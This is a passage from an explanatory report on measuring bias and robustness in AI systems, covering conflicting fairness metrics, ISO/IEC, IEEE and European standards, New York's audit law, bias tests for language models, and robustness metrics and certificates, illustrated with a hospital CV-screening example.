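The ratio takes no account of who is qualified. A second metric looks only at the qualified candidates:

true-positive rate = qualified candidates selected / all qualified candidates

The tool selects 40 of the 50 qualified candidates with blue shoes and 16 of the 20 with red shoes. Both rates are 80%, so the tool satisfies what researchers call equality of opportunity, which means that qualified candidates in both groups have the same chance of being selected.

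The unqualified candidates have a corresponding rate:

false-positive rate = unqualified candidates selected / all unqualified candidates

The false-positive rate is 5/50 in one group and 8/80 in the other, or 10% for both, which satisfies predictive equality. A tool that equalises both the true-positive and false-positive rates has "equalised odds". False positives may seem harmless to these candidates, who get an interview they would otherwise have missed, but they matter much more when a positive result means being refused bail or investigated for fraud.

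The hospital manager sees only the shortlist, and will want to know how far to trust it:

precision = qualified candidates selected / all candidates selected

Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is 40/45 (89%) for blue-shoe candidates and 16/24 (67%) for red-shoe candidates, so the tool lacks predictive parity. A third of the red-shoe candidates on the shortlist are unqualified, compared with a ninth of the blue-shoe candidates. A manager who notices this may start to discount every red-shoe candidate, including the qualified ones.

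The same tool is therefore fair by two of these metrics and unfair by the other two. The counts are correct, and data on more applicants would make the figures more certain but would not make them agree.

### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from the definitions. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. As a share of all the group's applicants, the qualified people selected are p × TPR, and the unqualified people selected are (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the first of these quantities divided by their sum, so the ratio of unqualified to qualified people on the shortlist is

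(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false-positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. The only exceptions are trivial or rare cases in which the tool selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones.

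In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for blue shoes and 0.25 for red shoes. To raise the precision for red shoes to 89% while still selecting 80% of the qualified candidates, the tool would need a false-positive rate of 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 2.5%. It would then select 2 unqualified red-shoe candidates instead of 8, which would reduce the total number of red-shoe candidates selected to 18 and the selection-rate ratio from 0.53 to 0.40. An unqualified blue-shoe candidate would be four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified red-shoe candidate.

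Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is

difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

which here is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, in which case it is useless. To pass the four-fifths rule with 45 blue-shoe candidates on the list, the hospital would have to select 36 red-shoe candidates. Only 20 are qualified, so at least 16 of the 36 would not be. It could instead keep the 24 red-shoe candidates and cut the blue-shoe candidates to 30, but then it would reject at least 20 qualified people.

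Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's developer replied that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded rearrest rates.

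Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 70% have the predicted property. The average score of people who have the property should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

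### Replies to the impossibility result

People agree on the algebra but draw different conclusions from it. One response is that exact equality is unnecessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) found that many models can come close to satisfying several metrics at once if small differences between groups are allowed. In the shoe example, suppose a better tool still finds 80% of the qualified candidates but wrongly selects only 3 candidates in blue shoes and 2 in red shoes. The false-positive rates are 6% and 2.5%, and the precision is 93% and 89%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the tool passes on true-positive rate, false-positive rate and precision.

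Improving the tool therefore eases the conflict between these three metrics, but it does much less to equalize selection rates. The better tool selects 43 blue-shoe and 18 red-shoe candidates, a ratio of 0.42, and even a perfect tool would select 50 and 20, a ratio of 0.40.

Some philosophers deny that most of these metrics measure fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts each toss from the coin's known chance alone. This seems fair to the people in both rooms. Yet if one room has more coins that favour heads, the error rates and precision will generally differ between the rooms. Only calibration is sure to hold in both. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't by themselves show unfairness.

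This is a strong argument against treating any gap as proof of discrimination. It helps less with hiring, because nobody has a label for a nurse's true chance of doing well. The hospital has only records made by people, some of whom may have been prejudiced.

Those records also determine the base rates. Suppose 30 red-shoe candidates are qualified, but the auditor counts only 20 because past managers gave the other 10 low ratings. The tool selects 16 of the 20. If it also selects 1 of the other 10, in line with its 10% rate for people labelled unqualified, it selects 17 of the 30, or 57%. The auditor would still report 80% for both groups. Part of an apparent conflict between metrics may therefore be measurement error, which the auditor cannot detect without better evidence of who is qualified.

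*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) proposes looking beyond the algorithm to the decision it serves and to the social conditions behind the groups' different base rates. For example, the hospital might interview people who score just below 60, or train promising applicants who lack a qualification. Such changes could help red-shoe candidates more than any adjustment to the scores. But most of them are up to the deployer, so a standard for the tool's provider cannot easily require them.

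A standards committee therefore cannot require equality on every metric when base rates differ. It can choose a metric itself or require someone else to choose one and give reasons.

### What the standards do with the conflict

TR 24027 has separate headings for equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. As a technical report it sets no requirements, and it does not specify which of these measures to use.

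ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791), a technical specification published in October 2024, covers systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number. The final draft, which national bodies voted on that summer, requires an organisation to identify the groups that unwanted bias could harm, including people who belong to several groups at once. Before evaluating the system, the organisation must set and justify tolerances for its correctness. Tolerances that concern outputs must be stated as numbers, such as a limit on false-positive or false-negative rates. The organisation must then compare the groups, document why it chose its metrics, and tell the relevant stakeholders about any difference and the reason for it.

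These rules stop an organisation from picking the most flattering metric after it sees the results, but it can still pick a convenient one beforehand. The provider of the CV tool could set a tolerance of five points for true-positive and false-positive rates, and pass with a selection-rate ratio of 0.53. It would fail by a wide margin if it chose precision instead. ISO/IEC call their techniques "agnostic of context", which is probably why they don't set a compulsory metric or a maximum gap.

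TS 12791 sets stricter requirements for what to test. The organisation has to test the whole system as well as the model, because data preparation and the user interface can introduce bias. It must also try extreme inputs for each group at risk. According to the draft, moving a system to a different population, as in the hospital's case, can change its bias and may require a new assessment. Some of the technical advice needs care, such as the statement that raising decision thresholds tends to give more people a positive outcome. That is true of a credit model that rejects people above a certain risk, but the hospital would shortlist fewer nurses if it raised its cut-off from 60 to 70.

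The engineers' association IEEE takes a similar approach in its standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Its working group describes the standard as centred on a "bias profile", which is a running record of every consideration about bias over the system's life, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The group separates productive bias, which guides a system's recommendations, from harmful bias, which feeds systemic inequality, according to IEEE's publication announcement. The standard also includes criteria for choosing validation data and guidelines for communicating the limits within which a developer has validated an algorithm (IEEE, 2024). The hospital might have learned from a statement of those limits that the CV tool was meant for accountants. Like TS 12791, the standard mostly makes organisations think about bias and keep records.

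Europe's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, could have greater legal weight. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them, but *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the article, notes that it leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Those bodies get little help from how other EU laws treat fairness. *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, reproduces the abstract of a study of four EU instruments, including the AI Act. The study starts from the premise that the legal meaning of "fairness" remains unclear.

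The working group in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 found measuring bias difficult. In June 2025 its convenor, Davenport, showed an outline of the standard with the note "help welcomed" on the clause about measures of bias (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025). The group reviewed its text at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and planned to send it to the European Commission by mid-June, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft opened for public comment in October.

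According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, providers must choose a metric and justify it, and they must set their error tolerances before testing. They record all of this in a bias profile within the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that providers cannot optimise every metric at once, and it places the burden on them to show that a system is acceptable. It requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes.

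The provider of the CV tool would therefore have to measure who gets a high score, but not necessarily who gets a job. This gap is significant because a cut-off of 60 or a manager's misreading of scores can create a difference between groups that the scores alone do not show. Two providers could also meet the standard with different metrics and tolerances, so a buyer could not compare their tools by compliance alone. The buyer would need to see the bias profiles, and Napolitano objects that only providers and authorities see them. Whether providers should choose the metrics and tolerances is as much a political question as a technical one.

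DIN, the German standards body, states on its project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), that the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read alone, this wording would let a provider avoid responsibility for a bias by writing a specification that allows it. For example, if the specification asks for applicants who resemble past employees, a preference for people without career breaks does not deviate from it. But the same sentence places the work in the context of the AI Act, and Article 10 defines the relevant biases by their effects, covering those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The final text would close this loophole if it stated clearly that these effects count whatever the specification says.

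All these comparisons also require the tester to know which group each person belongs to. Under TS 12791, organisations are to attach group membership to the training data for testing where they can identify it, even if the model never uses it. European law makes this harder for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity and health. According to Davenport in 2025, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers to process such data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The committee was not standardising that paragraph, partly because it permits something rather than requiring it, and partly because nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary". A provider could therefore be required to look for ethnic bias without being sure whether it may collect the data needed to find it.

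### A statutory metric in New York

New York City set a bias metric by law. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

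The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

This is the same selection-rate ratio, so the red-shoe candidates would have an impact ratio of 0.53. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the median. That makes audits easier to compare, but it can miss a problem at the cut-off an employer uses. Half of each group might score above the median, giving a ratio of 1, even though twice as many blue-shoe candidates as red-shoe ones pass a higher cut-off.

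The law requires employers to publish a standard ratio but sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.53 complies by publishing it, although the figure might help a candidate who sues under other laws. Because the calculation ignores qualifications, a low ratio could come from a prejudiced tool or from an accurate one applied to groups with different base rates.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, but could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered. If both of the CV tool's buyers were in New York, the hospital would almost certainly need an audit, but the accounting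 firm could argue that it isn't covered because its recruiter uses the score only as a second opinion.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, which misdirected three quarters of them. The law's exact formula produced little information about bias in New York because the law let employers determine its scope and the city rarely checked.

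### Bias tests for language models

The metrics above suit a tool that gives a yes-or-no result for each person. A chatbot writes text for many purposes, and there is often no list of qualified and unqualified people to compare its answers with. Developers mostly test chatbots with standard sets of prompts. US federal policy now also uses "bias" to mean ideological slant in chatbot answers, which is a different property.

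TS 12791 is about classification and regression, but in one sentence of the final draft, ISO/IEC also recommend three kinds of test for generative AI: benchmarks, counterfactual prompts and low-context prompts. One benchmark, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John. Another, Winogender, uses sentences about people in various occupations, varies only the gender of a pronoun, and tests whether a system connects the pronoun with the right person. A third, RealToxicityPrompts, gives a model the beginnings of sentences and measures how offensive the continuations are. Counterfactual prompts, which differ only in demographic details such as the name on a CV, test whether the outcome changes. Low-context prompts, such as the single word "leader", show what kind of person a model supplies when the user hasn't specified one.

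Evidence from the past two years gives little reason to think that benchmark scores predict a model's behaviour in use. In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum and colleagues compared short, standard tests of gender bias about occupations with longer, more realistic tasks that measured the same kinds of bias: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users and preparing exercises for people learning English. Results on the short tests did not correlate significantly with results on the realistic tasks, and using the short tests to choose the least biased model for those tasks was no better than choosing at random. Results on the realistic tasks also agreed poorly with one another. A model that avoids stereotypes in bedtime stories may therefore still use them in language exercises, so a provider would have to test each intended use. The study covers one kind of bias in a limited set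 of models, but its results are consistent with the low correlations that Desai and colleagues found between bias benchmarks.

Hiring tests show a similar sensitivity to the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models to decide whom to interview, and changed the names on CVs to suggest a different race or sex. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. But a year earlier, Wilson and Caliskan had ranked CVs with a different type of language model, which preferred names associated with white people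 in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. So a result from one model and prompt is poor evidence of which groups another model and prompt will favour.

A hospital that buys a CV-scoring tool built on a language model should therefore ask for tests that use nurses' CVs, the tool's actual prompt and the hospital's own cut-off. Changing only the names on those CVs is a good test for disparate treatment because everything else stays the same, but for the same reason it can miss disparate impact. If the tool lowers the score for every career break, Maria and John will get the same low score for the same interrupted career, and the test will show no bias, even though a larger share of the women who apply have taken such breaks. To detect this, the hospital would still have to compare the results of the men and women who actually apply.

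New international projects may supply more detailed methods. ETUC reports that by February 2026, ISO/IEC had approved a project on evaluating large language models (26200) and was voting on another (TS 26312) about bias in the AI that healthcare organisations use to deliver and allocate care. A bias test seems to depend on realistic tasks, which will be harder to specify for the language-model project than for the healthcare one because it is meant to serve healthcare, finance, education and public services together.

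## Robustness as performance that holds under stated changes

Language models that favoured some candidates only once the prompt became realistic are biased, and their behaviour also depends on circumstances that a tester may not think to vary. A robust system keeps performing well when circumstances change. ISO and IEC have defined robustness in two ways, but nobody could test a system against either as it stands.

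### "A variety of circumstances" and "any circumstances"

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary published in 2022, describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* combines this wording with the EU's idea of social robustness, which requires a system to take account of its environment as well. The ISO/IEC wording is too weak to serve as a requirement because almost any test satisfies it. For example, the provider of the CV tool could claim to meet it after trying two typefaces and two paper sizes.

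ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report usually cited as TR 24029-1, defines robustness as performance that holds "under any circumstances", which is too strong. A system that failed on one illegible page would not meet this definition, and no number of successful tests could show that a system did. According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in the input, but the definition also covers hardware failures.

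In the same report, ISO/IEC warn against goals such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data. A network could meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. Their improved version of the goal limits the inputs to the network's intended domain and names the metrics. It still does not specify how unfamiliar the inputs may be or how far performance may fall.

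### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) suggest that anyone who claims a system is robust should state which aspect of its performance must hold, under which perturbations, and in what setting. A perturbation is a stated change to a system's input or environment.

The first choice matters because some errors do more harm than others. A filter that selects videos for children needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks many acceptable videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms in exchange for a higher true-positive rate. If the picture quality drops, the video filter could let more harmful videos through even though its overall accuracy stays the same.

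The relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the model. Makers of self-driving cars have to consider deliberate attacks, which hardly concern an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Blur and bad weather affect images, and typing errors affect text.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, had already given robustness a more exact form, as a relation with four parts:

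| Part | Meaning | A possible choice for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable | Share of applicants on the correct side of the cut-off |
| Modifier | What changes | The format of the CV |
| Domain | Which changes count | Scans of the hospital's own forms, tilted by up to 5 degrees |
| Tolerance | How far the target may move | 3 percentage points |

In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

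d(T, T when M = m) ≤ α for every m in D

where d measures the distance between two values of the target, D is the domain and α is the tolerance. If the CV tool places 92% of applicants correctly when their CVs are typed, it must place at least 89% correctly for every kind of scan in the domain. Taken literally, the formula also penalises a tool that does much better on scans, so a standard would count only falls.

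A provider can make a robustness claim easier to meet by changing any of its four parts. The domain is probably the easiest to change unnoticed, since the wording "robust to changes of format" is the same whether or not the formats include scans.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical-image classifiers, both using the same kind of neural network, to show how much the setting matters. One team tested its kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths. The other trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the classifier separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change.

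Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in setting call for very different tests. The comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it shows which tests the two teams chose, not which changes each system had to withstand. The kidney-cancer team also took its training and test images from different institutions, so a change of hospital could have affected its classifier too, and both systems might have needed both tests.

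### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next.

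As Tamponi and colleagues point out, the article sets no parameters, metrics or thresholds. It acknowledges that measurement methods are still missing and leaves the Commission to develop them with others. Its two main phrases, "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", may also conflict. A recruitment tool with a three-point drop on scanned CVs might meet the first standard, but it would fail the second if the provider could have halved the drop by spending more.

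Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the European edition of TR 24029-1, is a technical report that gives background on methods and sets no requirements for providers to meet, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard.

The European standard that would set robustness requirements is at an early stage. The Commission's request to the standards bodies lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The committee first planned to cover them together. DIN's May 2025 project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes a joint Part 2 of prEN 18229 with general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular domains.

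By July 2026 that plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists transparency as Part 2 and has no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026 DIN began separate projects on accuracy, as Part 4, and robustness, as Part 5. CEN and CENELEC had accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with an original deadline of April 2025.

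### Three formulas

Engineers use several formulas to turn robustness into numbers. The narrowest concerns a single input. A model f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

where ε (epsilon) is the largest permitted change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the 24029 series, gives the example of a photograph of a car. The model must still answer "car" when someone rotates the photograph by any angle up to 5 degrees. A result of this kind covers that one photograph and no other.

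A global property covers all possible inputs. It is easier to specify when each input variable has its own meaning, as speed and altitude do in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A single pixel has no such meaning, so it is hard to describe in advance every image a camera might produce.

Local robustness doesn't require the answer to be right. A model that calls everything a car is locally robust at every input. A second formula adds correctness:

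worst-case accuracy = share of test cases that the model gets right under every permitted change

Suppose the CV tool places 96 of 100 applicants correctly when their CVs are clean. Tilted scans cause errors for four of the 96, faint print for another four, and handwritten notes for four more. Accuracy is 92% under each change, but worst-case accuracy is 84%, because 12 of the 96 are placed wrongly under at least one change. Worst-case accuracy is suited to measuring robustness against deliberate attacks, since an attacker will look for whichever change works.

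Users are often unsure exactly which changes to permit. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) treats this uncertainty mathematically. It uses "tolerance" to mean vagueness about the set of changes, whereas Freiesleben and Grote use the word for the permitted fall in performance. A test standard could handle the vagueness more simply by requiring tests a little beyond the stated limit, for example at 7 degrees when the limit is 5.

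The third formula suits changes that nobody makes on purpose:

performance drop = performance on reference data − performance on changed data

This is the first method in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of the series. The draft separates changes inside the intended domain from those outside it. If a speech recogniser is designed for the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is a change inside the domain and Austrian German is a change outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers doesn't make it suitable for them, but users can learn from the result what to expect.

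A change in the mix of users can alone lower accuracy. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 90%. In a clinic where four fifths of the speakers are women, accuracy falls to 87%, although the recogniser handles each speaker exactly as before. The draft treats this kind of shift as a robustness concern, while an auditor might record the ten-point gap between men and women as bias.

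*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that measuring robustness by accuracy and similar scores lacks a theoretical justification. In practice, accuracy can also stay the same when some of a classifier's answers change. For example, a classifier could be right about 94 out of 100 images both before and after a change, but not the same 94.

### A five-point tolerance

Suppose a road-sign classifier scores 94% on clean images, 91% with sensor noise and 83% in fog, which are drops of 3 and 11 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the same classifier with the same test results is robust if the list of changes contains only sensor noise, but not if it includes fog.

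Averaging the drops still requires choosing how to weight them. The simple average is 7 points, which fails. If the operator expects nine images with sensor noise for every one with fog, the weighted average is 3.8 points, which passes. Passengers travelling in fog still depend on the 83% result, whichever average the provider reports.

ISO/IEC's draft third part requires organisations to set and justify the threshold before the assessment, to examine each change separately where possible, and to test meaningful combinations of changes. These rules would make it hard to hide a bad result in an average. They would also show whether fog and sensor noise together cause a drop of more than 14 points, the sum of their separate drops. But the organisation still describes the intended domain, so it could exclude fog by describing the classifier as a product for clear weather.

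A limit on the drop can also favour a poor system. Another classifier might score 70% on clean images and 68% in fog. It would pass with a drop of two points, although it reads fewer signs in fog than the classifier that failed. A standard therefore needs a minimum score under each change as well as a maximum drop.

The measured drop is an estimate. If each score comes from a separate set of 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the drop from sensor noise is about 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the true drop could exceed the tolerance. With 2,000 images for each condition, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.6 points. Testing the same images with and without noise would usually narrow the interval further, because the two scores would then differ less by chance.

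### Tests, estimates and proofs

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 groups methods for assessing robustness as empirical, statistical or formal. It recommends using several together, because each covers only some aspects of robustness.

Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert judgement, can reveal changes that nobody had listed. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that diagnosed an eye disease in diabetic patients as well as certified specialists did. In a field study at clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. However, another team may not be able to reproduce results from these methods, since conditions and observers' judgements vary.

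The Thai case also raises the question of what counts as a failure. In the draft third part, ISO/IEC accept that an organisation can achieve robustness by having the system detect unsuitable inputs and hand control to a person. On that view, a model that refuses a dark image might be robust. The assessor would then need to measure how reliably the model recognises such images, and the clinic would need enough staff to deal with them.

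Statistical methods apply a metric to stated datasets, so others can repeat the calculation. They can cover a wide range of conditions and may find failures, but they cannot rule failure out because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Even a 100-pixel image with 256 levels for each of three colours has 256^300 possible versions, or about 10^722.

Some statistical methods estimate the probability that a random permitted change will alter the system's answer. A very low probability is good evidence that the system will withstand accidental changes such as sensor noise. It is weaker evidence that the system will withstand an attacker, who does not choose changes at random and needs to find only one that works.

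Formal methods check a whole set of inputs at once. In the procedure that ISO/IEC describe in the second part, an engineer writes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and uses software to check whether the model meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

One such technique, abstract interpretation, can track the range of values that each step of the network might produce. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later step subtracts one copy of it from another. The true result is always 0, but software that tracks the two copies separately will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such overestimates can accumulate from layer to layer until the software can no longer exclude a wrong answer, even if the network never gives one. More exact methods avoid some of these overestimates but take longer and may be unable to handle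 large networks.

A proof is stronger than a test, but only for the requirement that the engineer wrote down. A proof that covers rotations of up to 5 degrees, for example, does not show how the system performs in fog.

### A certificate for one image

Randomised smoothing combines statistical sampling with a mathematical guarantee. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on them all. The answer is the class that comes up most often. A small change to the original image can shift the share of copies in each class only slightly, so a class with a clear lead will remain the answer.

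Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large the change can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, and −1.28 for 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is

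R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so a careful provider would use cautious estimates. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies got the same label, the provider might assume a probability of only about 0.88, which would reduce the radius to just under 0.6. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs.

The unit of the radius means little to most users. Distance is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image, where each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. One of them alone could change by 0.64, more than half its range, without affecting the answer. But brightening the whole image by one step out of 255, which nobody would see, is a change of 1/255 × √150,528, or about 1.5, which is more than twice the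 radius.

The classifier may well give the same answer for the brighter image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. The certificate also doesn't cover most fog, shadow or rotation, because these usually alter many pixels at once, and the answer it does guarantee may be wrong. It applies only to this image and the smoothed classifier, so a company that sells the original classifier cannot rely on it.

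A provider can deal with this last problem by reporting the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least, say, 0.5. Engineers can use this figure to compare two classifiers on the same images, but a hospital or a transport authority would learn more from a table of scores under named conditions.

### Language models and agents

The distance between two images has a definition that everyone can apply. Changes to sentences are harder to measure, because inserting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may change nothing important. For text, the tester therefore has to specify which changes should affect the answer and which should not.

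ISO/IEC borrow examples of both kinds of test from CheckList, a method for testing language software. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in a typo, should not change the output. Adding a positive phrase to a review should not make sentiment-detection software much less confident that the review is positive. A recruitment chatbot needs both kinds of test. It should shortlist the same nurses whether the manager asks for "two years' experience" or "at least 24 months in the job", but the list may have to change if she asks for five years.

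The hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks fits the four-part relation well. The target was the gap in interview rates between groups, and the modifier was the prompt. The models' apparent fairness was not robust to realistic details in the prompt, which a test using only the plain prompt would not have revealed.

A chatbot can also express the same answer in many ways, so a person or a judge model has to decide whether two answers match. A judge model has to be robust too. One of Fiedler's judges was much better at grading one model than another. If a judge similarly handles one style of answer worse than another, its errors may look like a drop in the chatbot's performance.

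An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, often by using other software. Small drops in accuracy at each step can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to process a batch of applications, any error spoils the batch, and errors are independent. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 0.99^100, or 37%, of batches correctly. If a change lowers that rate to 98%, the agent completes only 13% of batches correctly. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their errors, so the fall may be smaller, but the example shows why a tolerance for an agent should apply to the whole task.

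The tools an agent uses can also change. Suppose the hospital's agent checks each nurse's licence in a national register before booking an interview, and the register starts returning dates in a new format. The agent might stop and ask for help, or it might misread the dates and reject nurses with valid licences. A test that recorded only whether the agent finished the job would count stopping as a failure, and might count the wrongful rejections as a success.

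Reachability properties, defined in the second part of the ISO/IEC series, can separate these outcomes. A reachability property specifies a set of states that an agent must reach or must avoid in a given environment. ISO/IEC's example is an aircraft system that must never reach a collision. For the hospital, "every suitable nurse has an interview" could be a goal state, and "the agent has rejected a nurse with a valid licence" a state to avoid.

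Checking such a property is much harder for a language-model agent than for an aircraft system. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences, and one that writes free text has far more. In the draft third part, ISO/IEC advise using statistical methods for reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, which rules out most language-model agents. Testers can still run an agent on realistic tasks with changed tools and count the failures, but they need a reliable way to recognise them. A judge that misses most failures, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, could report almost no drop in performance after a damaging change.

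### General and sector-specific standards

Someone has to decide which changes a system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. One standard is easier to write and keep up to date than twenty, and it also covers products that have no sector committee. The steps are much the same in every sector: describe the domain, list the changes, set a tolerance and measure the drop in performance.

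But the Joint Research Centre also wants the horizontal requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's formal request allows standards to include domain-specific specifications, and encourages this where relevant. Under the request, standards should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on how to apply them.

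Their own proposal is for horizontal standards to set out principles and terms, and for standards in each domain to list the relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, where providers could add new methods and report their experience. The repository would help because formal standards change slowly, while a benchmark can become obsolete within months.

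The proposal has weaknesses too. Tamponi and colleagues want an exhaustive list of perturbations for each domain, but accept that identifying every risk is unrealistic. Providers would also have an interest in suggesting tests that their own products pass. The suggestions would be only informative until the standards organisations adopted them, so a provider that used a new test from the repository could not be sure it would satisfy a regulator.

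The draft third part of the ISO/IEC series appeared a month after their paper. It addresses some of their criticism by requiring organisations to name the changes and fix a threshold in advance. However, it does not list the changes for any sector or set a figure for any threshold, and it covers only neural networks. ISO members finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The planned European standard on accuracy will not be specific to any sector either, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

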